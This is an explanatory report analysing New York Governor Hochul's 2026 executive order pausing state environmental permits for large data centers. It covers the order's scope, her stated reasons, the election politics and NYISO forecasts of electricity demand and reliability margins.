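# Governor Hochul's stated reasons for New York's 2026 data center moratorium

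## What the order does and the terms needed to judge it

Executive Order 62, which New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed on July 14, 2026, pauses certain state environmental permits for large data centers. It took effect immediately and applies to facilities that use, or can use, at least 50 megawatts of electricity. According to the Associated Press' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026), Hochul's reasons were that data center development threatens to raise utility bills, deplete natural resources and create uncertainty for New Yorkers. No other state had a statewide pause of this kind.

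The order followed a rush of requests to connect data centers to New York's grid. In May 2026, data centers totaling nearly 12 gigawatts (12,000 megawatts) were in the interconnection queue, the list of projects that have asked for a connection. More than 8 gigawatts of that had joined in 2025 alone. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), a law firm's summary, cites these figures from the order. Twelve gigawatts would equal 240 facilities of 50 megawatts each. But developers abandon many queued projects, and the Associated Press noted that New York had not so far been a destination for the biggest data centers.

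### What a large data center contains

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses computer servers. A large one holds thousands of servers, stacked in racks and connected by network equipment. It also has transformers that lower the voltage of power from the grid, batteries that supply power in the first moments of an outage, generators (usually diesel) that then take over, and a cooling plant. In a data center for artificial intelligence (AI), many of the servers have graphics processors or similar chips, which do many calculations in parallel. A single rack of recent AI servers can draw more than 100 kilowatts (0.1 megawatts).

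The chips turn nearly all of that electricity into heat, so the cooling has to run whenever they do. Some cooling systems evaporate water to carry the heat away. Others circulate the same liquid in a closed loop and cool it with fans or chillers, which generally uses less water on site but more electricity.

A data center's demand for electricity can stay nearly flat around the clock, whereas a home's tends to peak in the evening and an office's during the working day. Training, the process of building an AI model from data, can run for weeks or months with hardly a break. Users send requests at all hours, and an operator that has bought expensive chips loses money whenever they sit idle.

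### Megawatts and megawatt-hours

A megawatt (MW) measures the rate at which a customer uses electricity at a given moment. A megawatt-hour (MWh) measures an amount: what a customer uses by drawing one megawatt for one hour. The two stand to each other as speed stands to distance. A year has 8,760 hours, so a data center that drew 50 megawatts through every one of them would use

50 MW × 8,760 hours = 438,000 MWh.

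A household that uses 600 kilowatt-hours a month, which is fairly typical for New York, uses 7.2 MWh a year. The data center would use as much electricity as about 61,000 such households if it ran at its full rating all year. Few facilities do, and at an average of 80 percent of its rating it would use 350,400 MWh a year.

Comparisons with households are easy to misuse. The 61,000 homes use as much electricity over a year as the data center, but on a hot afternoon each home draws far more than its yearly average. If each draws 2.5 kilowatts, 50 megawatts serves only 20,000 of them. Planners need the megawatts at the hour of highest demand to judge whether the power plants and wires can cope, and the megawatt-hours to estimate how much fuel the plants will burn. Even specialists confuse the units. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) gives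 the threshold as "50 megawatts of energy", although a megawatt is a unit of power.

### Which facilities the order covers

The order defines a data center as a facility, or a group of facilities on the same or adjoining sites, that houses servers or other computing or telecommunications equipment for storing, processing, distributing or managing data. The fullest account of the wording is in Trinity Consultants' *New York Pauses NYSDEC Permitting with First Moratorium for Large Data Centers* (2026). Three features then mark out the data centers that fall under the order:

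- They contain uninterruptible power supplies, specialized cooling for high-density computing, or cybersecurity systems for secure operation.
- They provide data storage, cloud computing or content delivery, to customers or to the owner's own business, often around the clock.
- They consume or can consume 50 megawatts or more.

Almost any modern data center has backup power and security systems and offers storage or cloud computing, so in practice the 50-megawatt threshold determines which ones meet the definition. The definition doesn't require a site to be used for artificial intelligence, so a site of that size that only stored files would also count.

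The threshold depends on how much power a facility "can consume", so an operator cannot escape the order by promising to run a 60-megawatt site at 40 megawatts. Splitting a project between neighboring plots does not help either, because facilities on contiguous sites count as one data center, according to Phillips Lytle's *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026). A project can avoid the order by staying below 50 megawatts, and Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) advises clients to consider whether they can restructure a project to do so. A 49-megawatt facility at full load would still use 429,240 MWh a year.

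It is unclear whether the 50-megawatt threshold applies to the computing equipment or to the whole facility. Trinity Consultants and Davis Polk apply it to the computing equipment, while DLA Piper applies it to the facility, presumably including cooling. If a site draws 60 megawatts and uses a fifth of that for cooling and other overheads, its computing equipment draws 48 megawatts, so the order covers the site only under DLA Piper's reading. The difference affects only projects near the threshold, but developers have an incentive to design such projects to avoid the order.

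A 50-megawatt data center typically has a floor area of 150,000 square feet or more, according to the law firm Cuddy & Feder. The governor's office calls everything the order covers "hyperscale," but the industry typically uses that word for data centers of more than 100 megawatts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

The order exempts facilities above the threshold if their primary use is manufacturing, research, education or medical care. Research includes quantum computing and biomedical work. Education includes academic research at accredited colleges and universities, as well as Empire AI, a consortium of New York research institutions that shares an AI computing center. Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S.* describes research as "defined broadly", so a company that builds AI models could argue that its work counts. The exemptions depend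 on a facility's purpose rather than its electricity demand, even though a 50-megawatt university facility puts the same load on the grid as a commercial one of that size.

### Which permits the state is holding

Hochul directed the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC), which issues state environmental permits, to hold the applications covered by the order "in abeyance", meaning that DEC sets them aside without approving or refusing them. According to Davis Polk, the hold covers applications for a discretionary permit, license or similar approval that concern the construction or expansion of a large data center and that DEC had not determined to be complete before July 14, 2026. Applications that arrive after that date are also put on hold.

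A permit is discretionary if officials have to use judgment and may refuse it or attach conditions. It is ministerial if they must grant it to anyone who meets written criteria. Davis Wright Tremaine lists certain wetlands, air, water and stormwater permits among those the hold may reach. Davis Polk and Hodgson Russ both identify registrations and coverage under the state's existing general permits for water discharges as ways to avoid the hold. A general permit sets standard conditions for a class of activity, and a builder obtains coverage by agreeing to meet them. So an 80-megawatt project that would fill a protected wetland has to stop, but one of the same size on dry, cleared land may be able to proceed if it needs only ministerial approvals.

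"Complete" is also a procedural term. It means DEC has everything it needs to start judging an application, which it can still reject. Large projects tend to reach this stage late because, under the state's environmental review rules, an application that requires a full impact statement is not complete until the lead agency has accepted a draft of that statement. A developer could have spent years and a lot of money on a site and still have had an incomplete application in July.

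Whether the order covers a project depends on the status of its DEC applications, not on whether construction has started, as DLA Piper notes. Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, find nothing in the text that extends the hold to permit renewals for work already under way, but they warn builders that DEC may read it more broadly. They also note that before DEC declares any application complete, it may require the applicant to state whether the project involves a data center, so a developer cannot avoid the hold by describing the building as something else.

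Towns, villages, cities and counties can still decide on zoning, site plans and building permits, and the order leaves in place the pauses some municipalities have adopted. A project that needs no discretionary approval from DEC could go ahead on local permits alone, but where that approval is required, a town's consent cannot replace it. Local discussion of particular sites has continued. The news site Fingerlakes1.com reported in *New York reviews AI data centers* (2026) that the company TeraWulf planned an open house on December 1 about its proposed data center in Lansing, near Ithaca.

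Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* goes further than the other summaries and describes the hold as a temporary bar on environmental reviews of individual projects. That can hardly include reviews by town boards, which often have to complete one before they approve a site plan, so it probably means the reviews that DEC would have led.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine also considers it legally unsettled whether Hochul has the authority to suspend permit processing this way, and whether the order creates new regulatory requirements without formal rulemaking.

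### How long the pause lasts

The governor's office announced a pause of up to one year, and news reports such as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) repeated the figure. Under the order, however, the pause ends when the Department of Public Service (DPS) completes a statewide review, called a generic environmental impact statement (GEIS), and submits the final version with its findings. The order sets no deadline for DPS to do this. On the day of the signing, Phillips Lytle pointed out the mismatch between the order and the press release, and Davis Wright Tremaine also finds no deadline in the order.

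Kosek and Lee are the exception in writing that the final statement is due within 12 months, but in the same alert they call the one-year figure a target and name DPS's findings as the actual trigger. The confusion may come from the order's 12-month deadline for a different document, a DEC report on water withdrawals. The safest reading is that the governor's office expects the pause to last one year but nothing in the order ends it at that point, and it could also end sooner.

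An environmental impact statement normally examines one project. A generic one examines a whole class of projects, here the construction and operation of data centers across the state. It must cover energy demand, water use and quality, air quality, noise, and disproportionate effects on disadvantaged communities. Such a review moves through fixed stages:

1. The agency publishes a draft scope, which lists what it intends to study.
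2. It takes comments and settles the final scope.
3. It writes a draft statement and takes comments again, with a public hearing.
4. It publishes the final statement.
5. It adopts findings, which record its conclusions and how it weighed harms against benefits.

The Public Service Commission (PSC), which DPS staffs, issued the draft scope on September 17, 2026, as Fingerlakes1.com reported in *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026). That was 65 days after the order. The pause was still in effect on December 1, and most of these stages were still to come. Cuddy & Feder warns that generic reviews can take a long time.

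The review takes place within an older case, the Energize NY proceeding (Case 26-E-0045), which covers how large electricity users connect to the grid and what they pay. The New York Public Service Commission opened the case on February 12, 2026, with its *Order Instituting Proceeding and Soliciting Comments* (2026). The case has its own deadlines, which are sometimes confused with the end of the pause. Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review* lists a technical conference before December 31, 2026, and a DPS white paper with a full set of proposals by February 12, 2027. The conference took place on October 28, according to Earthjustice's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026). The white paper may well affect what data centers pay, but its publication will not end the pause on permits.

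A statute may still supersede parts of the order. In June the Legislature passed its own moratorium, which starts at 20 megawatts. Earthjustice's *AI Data Centers Must Bring Their Own NEW, RENEWABLE Energy* (2026), a statement dated December 4, reports that Hochul has indicated she will sign it.

### Who controls what

Four bodies matter for the claims about electricity and the environment, and their powers barely overlap.

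| Body | What it controls | Bearing on an electricity bill |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) | State permits for air emissions, protected wetlands, water withdrawals and discharges | None directly |
| Public Service Commission (PSC) | The rates and service of the state's investor-owned utilities, including the terms for large customers | Sets delivery charges |
| Department of Public Service (DPS) | Analysis and proposals for the commission | Advises on those charges |
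| New York Independent System Operator (NYISO) | The high-voltage grid, the wholesale power markets and the interconnection queue | Runs the markets that produce supply and capacity prices |

DEC issues the permits on hold, and it is the only body in the table with no direct role in electricity prices. For the rest, Hochul had to work through other state agencies. She told DPS to form a working group on how data centers connect to the grid and to consider a fund through which data centers would help pay for improvements. According to Hodgson Russ, the commission may then create new service classifications, which determine a customer's rates and terms. DEC must report within a year on whether its water withdrawal rules suit very large users, and the state's economic development agency must give localities guidance on negotiating benefits from developers.

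NYISO is a nonprofit corporation regulated by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, so a governor cannot order it to change its market rules or clear its queue. The commission has begun its own inquiry and, according to Phillips Lytle, in June 2026 required NYISO and the owners of New York's transmission lines to justify how they connect large loads.

### The parts of an electricity bill

Ratepayers are the people and businesses that pay utility bills. Their electricity bills have four parts, and a large data center could affect each part differently.

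Supply is the electricity itself, priced per kilowatt-hour. New York's utilities own few power plants and buy most of what they sell through the wholesale market, though customers may choose another supplier. NYISO accepts the cheapest offers first until it has met demand, and the most expensive offer it accepts sets the price for everyone, with adjustments for congestion on the lines. Suppose the last plant's offer is $40 per MWh, and a new data center requires the next plant, at $50. Every buyer in that hour's market then pays $10 more per MWh, although the data center uses only a small share of the electricity. Utilities reduce these swings by fixing some prices in advance.

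Capacity payments compensate power plants for being available when demand is high, whether or not they run. Each electricity supplier must have enough capacity to cover its customers' share of the forecast peak plus a reserve. The state's reliability margin is the generating capacity beyond the forecast peak and required reserves, and the capacity price tends to rise as this margin shrinks. Most household bills include the cost of capacity in the supply charge, so few ratepayers see it listed separately.

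Delivery charges pay for the local utility's wires, poles, substations and staff. The PSC sets these charges in rate cases, in which a utility presents its costs and the commission divides them among classes of customers. Because most of these costs are fixed, a big new customer can raise or lower the charge. A utility with $100 million a year in fixed costs and annual sales of 10 million MWh would charge an average of $10 per MWh. If a new data center uses 438,000 MWh a year and needs no new equipment, the average falls to $9.58. If the utility has to spend another $10 million a year to serve the data center and spreads that over all its customers, the average rises to $10.54. If the data center never arrives or leaves early, the other customers may have to keep paying for equipment that nobody uses, which is known as a stranded cost.

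Taxes and surcharges make up the rest of the bill. The surcharges fund public programs such as energy efficiency and clean power, and state policy determines most of them. Surcharges can rise in a year when no data center connects to the grid, so a household cannot tell from the total on its bill whether data centers caused an increase.

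## What Hochul said and what each reason claims

Hochul gave her reasons in one sentence on the day she signed the order. She said that building data centers "threatens to hike up utility bills", and that it could also "deplete our natural resources" and create uncertainty for the state's residents. She gave no figures for any of the three. The sentence comes from her office's press release, which WebWire distributed as *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*.

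Hochul worded her reasons differently at the signing, an event beside the East River in Brooklyn. Hughes and Chayes (2026), in *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*, quote her as saying that "progress shouldn't arrive at a higher utility bill, depleted water supply, or noise pollution". King (2026), in *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*, has "arrive with", which makes better sense. She now mentioned only water rather than "natural resources" in general, and noise instead of uncertainty. She added that the state had "no choice but to address these challenges created by these massive facilities", which suggests that the harm had already begun. Leib (2026), in *New York Gov. Kathy Hochul announces moratorium on data centers*, likewise reports that she described an immediate need to act. This urgency seems inconsistent with the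 fact that the biggest data centers had not yet come to New York.

The order itself gives longer and more careful reasons, which ISOC LIVE summarizes in *New York State E.O. 62*. Hochul starts from the nearly 12 gigawatts of requests for grid connections and mainly argues that the state's existing rules are not ready for growth on that scale. She cites large-scale water use that could strain aquifers, surface waters and public infrastructure while climate change is altering rainfall and drought. She also cites growth in electricity demand that makes the state's clean energy targets harder to meet, and investments by utilities in anticipation of demand that may not fully materialize. The last group of concerns is local and covers air and water quality, noise, lighting and quality of life. The law firm Thompson Hine, in *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers*, also lists the reliability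 of the electricity supply among the order's concerns.

Hochul's one-sentence statement does not include the strongest justification for a pause, which is that the rules are not ready. If existing rules could already prevent the harms, the state would only have to apply them.

### Turning the reasons into claims

"Threatens to" makes the sentence a forecast. It could be true even if no data center has yet raised a New Yorker's bill, and a bill that rose for some other reason doesn't confirm it. Hochul didn't give the size, date or likelihood of the harm, as a proper forecast would, so readers have to supply them. A fair reading is that, under the rules in force in July 2026, the large data centers that developers wanted to build would probably cause these harms within several years.

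"Hike up utility bills" could refer to higher market prices for electricity or capacity, or to grid costs shifted onto other customers. The governor's office seems to have meant both. In a headline on its release, it promised that New Yorkers will not pay for "transmission and infrastructure build outs", which are grid costs. Its plan to make data centers supply their own power mostly addresses prices. The phrase also doesn't specify how large an increase counts as a hike. If the supply price rose by $10 per MWh, a household using 600 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $6 more each month. Readers could disagree about whether that is a hike, so a dollar estimate is more useful than a yes or no.

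"Deplete" literally means to use up. An aquifer is being depleted if its level falls year after year because users take out more than rain puts back. The order's word, "strain", describes a milder and more common problem. A town with plenty of water in its lake may still lack the pumps or treatment capacity to supply a large new customer on the hottest day of the year. Evidence of strain would not show depletion, though a strained system can still be expensive to fix.

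"Uncertainty" is the hardest reason to test because Hochul named no measure for it. Elsewhere in the release, her office refers to "speculative large loads that create uncertainty and increase costs", meaning proposed data centers that may never be built. If that is what she meant, the harm is higher bills, and treating uncertainty as a separate reason would count that harm twice. But she spoke of uncertainty "for New Yorkers", which could also mean that residents don't know what a developer will build near them, or that town boards don't know what terms to ask for.

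| Reason | Claim to test | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility bills | Data centers raise the market price of electricity or capacity | Prices modeled with the new data centers clearly exceed prices modeled without them | New supply keeps pace, or fuel costs explain the increase |
| Utility bills | Other customers pay for grid equipment that data centers need | Rate cases in which a data center's payments fall short of the cost of serving it | Payments that cover the full cost, even if the data center leaves early |
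| Natural resources | Data centers help exhaust a water source | Water levels that fall year after year while data centers consume a large share | Total consumption well below what the source yields in a dry year |
| Natural resources | Data centers strain a water system | Peak-day demand close to the limit of the pumps, pipes or treatment plant | Spare capacity on the hottest days, or cooling that needs little water |
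| Uncertainty | Utilities spend money on data centers that never arrive | Equipment built for projects that developers later shrink or cancel | Developers pay in advance or post security |
| Uncertainty | Residents and towns cannot tell what is coming or on what terms | Proposals that keep changing, undisclosed users, unsettled rules | Published rules, and plans that stay the same through review |
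| Noise | Data centers make nearby homes louder | Sound readings at the property line before and after opening | Readings that stay within the local limit |

### Harm elsewhere, harm in New York, and the need for a pause

Each claim raises three separate questions: whether the harm has happened elsewhere, whether it is likely in New York, and whether preventing it requires a moratorium.

Experience in other states can answer the first question but only helps with the second. Electricity markets differ in their rules and spare capacity, and water conditions vary even more from place to place. Scientific American quotes the energy-efficiency researcher Jonathan Koomey, who considers the critical question to be where to put data centers so that they do the least harm to the people around them. The same article describes southern Nevada, where water is so scarce that the regional authority supported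 a halt to evaporative cooling in new commercial and industrial buildings. Nevada's experience is of little use in judging a site beside Lake Ontario, but it suggests an alternative to a pause, because the Nevada measure restricts one cooling technology and lets a data center go ahead with a different one.

At the signing, Hochul justified the pause by saying that state agencies need time to develop a framework. A data center can run for decades, so if the state approved several under weak rules, better rules a year later might come too late to change where they stand or how they draw water. This argument depends on some large projects having been close enough to approval to get their permits before the new rules were ready. If none were, the pause prevents little in its first year. The argument also depends on the harm being hard to reverse. Regulators can change an electricity rate after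 a data center opens, but they can't easily move the building away from a wetland. A pause is therefore easier to defend for siting and water than for rates.

### How her position developed

Hochul had promoted AI for years before the order. Her fiscal year 2025 budget launched Empire AI, which the order later exempted. In her 2026 State of the State program she announced the Energize NY initiative, under which data centers would pay more for their energy or supply their own. That plan assumed companies would build data centers in New York and dealt with who should pay.

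Hochul had also raised concerns about bills before July. ABC7 New York's *Gov. Hochul signs executive order pausing new AI data centers* (2026) reports that earlier in the year she had softened the state's goals for cutting greenhouse gases, citing energy costs for consumers. This makes it less likely that she invented the first reason to justify the moratorium. It also suggests that the state's clean energy targets, another concern in the order, matter less to her than the cost of power.

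On June 4 the Legislature passed its own moratorium, the Responsible Data Center Development Act. The Senate passed it 44–16 and the Assembly 102–39, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction*. The bill would also require data centers to get at least a third of their energy from renewable sources and to fund benefits for their host communities. Hochul did not say whether she supported the bill. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* reports only that her office would review it.

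Campaigners for the bill said Hochul was hesitating. Their petition, *NY Just Passed a Moratorium on Data Centers*, states that she had suggested leaving the issue to municipalities. This paraphrase comes from her opponents, so it is weaker evidence than a direct quotation. The campaigners replied that volunteer planning boards were no match for billion-dollar companies. Newsday's *Legislature moves ahead on plan to slow data centers* (2026) reports that Senator Rachel May, a Syracuse Democrat, made a similar point in the debate, saying the complexes raise questions for local boards that are "beyond their normal capacity."

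According to Reisman (2026), in *Hochul to approve nation's first state-level data center pause*, POLITICO had reported by the end of June that the governor was considering a pause by executive order. She signed the order 40 days after the Legislature's vote. The Washington Examiner is only partly right to treat this as a reversal. She moved from charging data centers to holding up their permits, but the plan to charge them continued alongside the pause. Towns also kept their power over zoning, with state guidance on bargaining with developers. If she once thought siting was a local matter, the order is partly consistent with that view.

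Hochul issued an order even though a bill had already passed. Her office said the order let her respond more quickly to residents' concerns, and that she might still sign the bill (Hughes, 2026, *Gov. Kathy Hochul puts 1-year pause on large data centers in NYS*). There were also worries that working through the legislation with Assembly and Senate leaders would take time. According to ABC7 New York, her office called the bill complex and said it needed more work.

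The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Hochul could have signed the bill in July, but only as the Legislature wrote it, and changes would have required negotiation. On September 2, *Long list of bills await action by Hochul* (Hughes, 2026) included it among the hundreds of bills she had yet to decide on. Hughes also notes that Hochul often leaves large or controversial bills until late in the year, so some of the delay was due to her own habit. Writing the order herself was faster, and it also let her set the threshold at 50 megawatts instead of 20 and exempt manufacturing and biomedical research, which the bill might have affected. Hughes and Chayes report that even at the higher threshold, the order covers most of the data center proposals then pending with the grid operator.

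### The election

Hochul signed the order 16 weeks before she stood for re-election. ABC7 New York linked the order to her campaign and to tight congressional races, where Democrats wanted to show they were dealing with high utility bills. Reisman pointed out that the pause would probably outlast the election.

She had reason to expect the moratorium to be popular. From June 17 to 23, the Siena Research Institute (2026) polled 1,120 registered voters on several measures the Legislature had passed, including "a one-year moratorium on new permits for large data centers in New York". Forty-six percent called it good for New York, 21 percent called it bad, and the rest were in the middle or had no opinion. Cost of living was the most important issue for 53 percent of voters.

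Siena polled likely voters again on August 3–6, after the order, this time asking whether the moratorium was "the right decision or the wrong decision for the state". The *Siena Poll of Likely New York State Voters* (Siena Research Institute, 2026) reports that 52 percent called it right and 25 percent called it wrong. According to the detailed tables (Siena Research Institute, 2026), 691 people answered, and the margin of error was 4.6 points.

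| Group | June: good / bad for New York | August: right / wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46% / 21% | 52% / 25% |
| Democrats | 53% / 16% | 61% / 23% |
| Republicans | 40% / 27% | 40% / 27% |
| Independents and others | 40% / 24% | 51% / 24% |

The rise in support from 46 to 52 percent can't be attributed to the order, because the question wording and the population surveyed both changed. Fewer people were undecided in August, so opposition rose too, and supporters' lead barely changed, from 25 points in June to 27 in August. The support among Republicans is more striking, since about four in five of them intended to vote for Hochul's opponent.

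The moratorium is popular, but Siena's June poll did not ask voters how important it was to them. Data centers were not among the six issues the poll offered, and only 1 percent of voters named an issue outside those six as the most important. WSHU's *New statewide poll shows voters put affordability, data center moratorium at top* (2026) nevertheless reads the poll as if voters had ranked the moratorium among their priorities.

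Results in other polls varied with the question. A Siena poll of Long Islanders for Newsday found 47 percent in favor of the Legislature's pause and 19 percent against, close to the statewide result. The Empire Center, a free-market think tank, commissioned *Opinion Poll 2026* (2026), a survey of 600 likely voters in the week before the order. In its questions on conditions for data centers, 59 percent wanted to require steps to keep energy prices from rising. The Empire Center treated the result as an argument against a "temporary ban", but voters can want both a pause and conditions, and Hochul's stated purpose for the pause was to write conditions.

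The issue also set her apart from her Republican opponent, Nassau County Executive Bruce Blakeman. In June he called a moratorium "too broad" and said it "makes us less competitive with other states". He wanted to judge each application separately and let willing communities accept data centers if developers offered enough in return. On the day of the order he blamed Hochul for the state's high utility costs. His position on the pause was less popular than hers, even among Republicans.

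It is unclear whether any of this won Hochul votes. Her lead over Blakeman in Siena's polls fell from 52 to 32 percent in June to 49 to 39 percent in August. The order did not necessarily cause the drop, because Siena had switched from registered to likely voters, and the share of Republicans in its sample rose from 22 to 31 percent. In August, likely voters thought she would do better than Blakeman on New York's energy future, but only by 47 to 42 percent. The Associated Press' *Democrat Kathy Hochul wins reelection for governor in New York* (2026) reports that the AP called the race at 9:00 p.m. on November 3, and WSHU's *Kathy Hochul re-elected New York governor, defeats Bruce Blakeman* (2026) describes an easy victory. She had led every Siena poll of the race since December 2025, so her win cannot show what the order contributed.

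Hochul likely had an electoral motive, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. She could have signed the order in July because she sincerely expected data centers to raise bills, or only to win votes. Events after the election fit the first explanation a little better, because the pause stayed in force and by early December she had reportedly indicated that she would sign the Legislature's stricter bill. This is weak evidence, though, since she still had legislators and environmental groups to satisfy.

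Hochul's motive affects how far to trust her word, but not whether her reasons are sound. If data centers would raise the price of capacity in New York, they would do so whatever her motive. But a politician with votes to win may exaggerate a danger, so her claim that bills are under threat should count for little without market data or rate filings to support it. The companies and unions that want to build data centers have their own interests, so their forecasts need the same checking.

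Polls cannot replace that checking either. In an April Fairleigh Dickinson University poll, two-thirds of New Jersey voters favored a temporary halt to data center construction. The poll's director said that "rightly or wrongly, voters blame data centers for their increased electricity bills" (quoted in Friedman, 2026, *Most NJ voters want temporary halt to building data centers, poll finds*).

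## How much new electricity demand is likely

The effect of data centers on bills and the grid depends on how much electricity they use. The order's figure of nearly 12 gigawatts is the total amount requested. NYISO, which receives the requests, expects new data centers to add about 1.7 gigawatts of demand by 2036, roughly a seventh as much. Even that would be a lot for a grid with very little spare capacity.

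### What the 12 gigawatts counts

Some of these requests probably come from factories, although the order describes them all as data centers. NYISO's *Power Trends 2026* (2026), the operator's annual report, reports that 51 large projects totaling 12,670 MW were in the queue on May 1, 2026, including chip factories, other advanced manufacturing and hydrogen production as well as data centers. NYISO MMU's *2025 State of the Market Report* (2026), the yearly review by the independent monitor of the state's power markets, gives the order's figure of over 8 gigawatts for 2025, but for large customers of every kind. Data centers may still make up most of that total.

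The queue also leaves out some data centers. Large customers have to join only if they would draw more than 10 MW from the high-voltage grid or more than 80 MW from a utility's local lines. A 60 MW data center on a local line therefore does not have to join the queue, although the order covers it.

### Why the queue overstates what developers will build

A request to connect to the grid costs very little compared with a data center, so a developer can file one before it has a tenant or the money to build. Some developers file requests for several sites and mean to build on only one. Others request the most power a site could need, then build in stages or stop after the first. If a developer requests 300 MW at each of three sites, builds at one and uses two-thirds of the power it requested there, the queue will have included 900 MW of requests for a project that needs 200 MW from the grid.

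NYISO discourages speculative requests from power plant developers by requiring deposits and penalizing withdrawals. Large customers go through a separate process. Mondaq's *New York State Public Service Commission Initiates New Proceeding to Address Interconnection* reports that the PSC's Energize NY proceeding covers speculative requests.

There is little evidence on how many of the large projects proposed in New York get built. Large customers with about 500 MW of demand, mostly cryptocurrency mines, started operating in the past decade, according to NYISO MMU. That is about 4 percent of the 12,670 MW that developers have requested, but it is not a reliable completion rate because most of the requests date from 2025, too recently for the projects to have been finished or abandoned. In May 2026, only one of the 51 projects was under construction, and 33 had yet to complete NYISO's study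 of their effect on the grid.

Power plants have a longer record of seeking grid connections than data centers do. Since 2019, 106 supply projects totaling 14,285 MW have completed NYISO's connection process. Only 14 of them, with about a third of the capacity, were under construction when NYISO published its report. The developers had all paid for detailed studies, which most data centers in the queue have not completed. The one-third figure is a reason for caution about any queue, but it can't be used as a completion rate for data centers because wind and solar farms face different obstacles.

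Grid operators elsewhere also discount requests. PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, lowered its near-term forecast in January 2026, partly because of better vetting of data center requests, according to the American Public Power Association. Forecasts can still be too high after such discounts. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) concludes that American utilities have probably overstated data center demand in their forecasts.

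### NYISO's forecasts

NYISO's forecasters judge whether each project is mature enough to include in the forecast, how quickly its demand will grow, and whether it could cut that demand when the grid is short of power. The grid may run short if NYISO leaves out projects that later open, and ratepayers may pay for unneeded power plants if it plans for projects that never open.

| Date of forecast | Requests in the queue | New demand NYISO expected from large customers |
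|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 29 projects, 6,055 MW | 2,500 to 4,000 MW by 2035 |
| May 2026 | 51 projects, 12,670 MW | Up to about 2,880 MW by 2040 |
| November 2026 | Not given | About 2,700 MW by 2036 |

The July 2025 figures come from NYISO's web page on energy-intensive projects. Over the next ten months, the queue doubled but the forecast hardly changed. The forecasters seem to have considered most of the new requests unlikely to succeed or too early in development to count. If the projects were too early, the forecast could still rise as they advance.

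The November forecast is the most useful one because it separates data centers from factories. Fingerlakes1.com, in *When data centers use power could shape New York’s grid shortfall* (2026), reports that the split is about 1,700 MW for data centers and 1,000 MW for manufacturers. Popa and Burrell (2026), in *2026 RNA*, had already given the 2,700 MW total in a draft they presented for NYISO nine days after Hochul signed the order. NYISO had gone over its main assumptions with the industry in May, so the matching totals do not show that it expects the pause to have no effect.

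NYISO also publishes a lower and a higher case each year in the Gold Book, its official forecast report. NYISO's *2026 Gold Book Forecast Graphs* (2026) explains how the cases differ. The baseline includes selected projects from the queue and some from outside it. The lower case has less growth from large customers, and the higher case adds projects that the baseline leaves out. The cases also differ in economic growth, the growth of electric heating, and the number of electric vehicles in New York in 2040, which is about 2 million in the lower case, 4 million in the baseline and 5 million in the higher case. The gap between the high and low forecasts is therefore a poor measure of data center demand in particular.

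NYISO (2025) gave a range for large customers alone in slides prepared a year earlier. The baseline was 2,567 MW by 2035, and other scenarios exceeded 4,000 MW, more than one and a half times as much. Scaling 1,700 MW of data centers by the same ratio gives an upper bound of about 2,650 MW. For a lower bound, if the next decade repeated the last one, all large customers together would add about 500 MW. These bounds are rough and are not NYISO forecasts, but a figure far outside them needs a good explanation, and the 12 gigawatts is more than four times the upper bound.

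NYISO forecasts less growth than the queue implies, but it still expects data centers alone to add more than three times as much demand in the next ten years as all large customers added in the last ten. Some of that growth may be close. *2027-2028 IRM PBC*, a NYISO presentation (Sealander, 2026), reports a summer peak forecast of 32,024 MW for the next study of required capacity, 376 MW above the previous forecast. About 276 MW of the increase is in the state's northernmost zone, where the winter forecast rose by 271 MW. The presentation does not give the cause, but a nearly equal rise in summer and winter in a thinly populated area suggests large customers running around the clock rather than households buying air conditioners.

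### Micron and the other factories

The order exempts New York's best-known factory project, the memory-chip complex that Micron plans near Syracuse, because its purpose is manufacturing. Chip plants and data centers both run day and night, and NYISO classes chip fabrication and many data centers as customers with limited ability to reduce their demand. A chip plant that drew 500 MW would need as much generating capacity as ten data centers at the order's threshold.

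Manufacturers account for about 1,000 MW of the 2,700 MW increase, and NYISO would have to plan for that demand even if no new data centers opened in New York. News coverage often attributes the whole increase to data centers, as in the headline of Business Standard's *New York faces looming power shortage as data centre demand surges* (2026). Doing so overstates data center demand by almost 60 percent.

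### How much capacity the grid has to spare

In April 2026, NYISO warned that it would have a reliability margin of only 417 MW in the coming summer, as Hodgson Russ' *NYISO Forecast for Summer 2026* reported. NYISO counts imports as well as in-state plants, and sets aside reserves in case a large plant or line fails:

34,615 MW of resources − 31,578 MW of peak demand − 2,620 MW of reserves = 417 MW.

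This is about 1.3 percent of peak demand. A small forecast error or a hotter day than planners expected could erase it.

A few years earlier the margin had been 2,227 MW. Data centers cannot have caused much of the fall, because so few large customers had opened. Plant closures explain far more. According to NYISO, plants totaling 4.4 gigawatts have shut down in New York since 2019, and developers have added only 2.9 gigawatts. The effective loss is larger than the net 1.5 gigawatts, because much of the new supply is wind and solar, which is less dependable at the peak than the same capacity of gas.

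State policy contributed to the closures. In 2019 DEC, the agency now holding the data center permits, adopted a rule that required the oldest and dirtiest plants to install cleaner technology, stop running for part of the year or close. The rule reduced air pollution, but it also removed capacity that the state now needs. NYISO has had to keep some of these plants available, and its *Updates on Comprehensive System Planning Process* (2026) lists generators at Gowanus and Narrows in New York City as needed until May 2029.

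### What the requests would do to the margin

If every project in the order's 12 gigawatts opened and drew its full power at the moment of highest demand, the total would equal 38 percent of the forecast peak:

12,000 MW ÷ 31,578 MW = 0.38.

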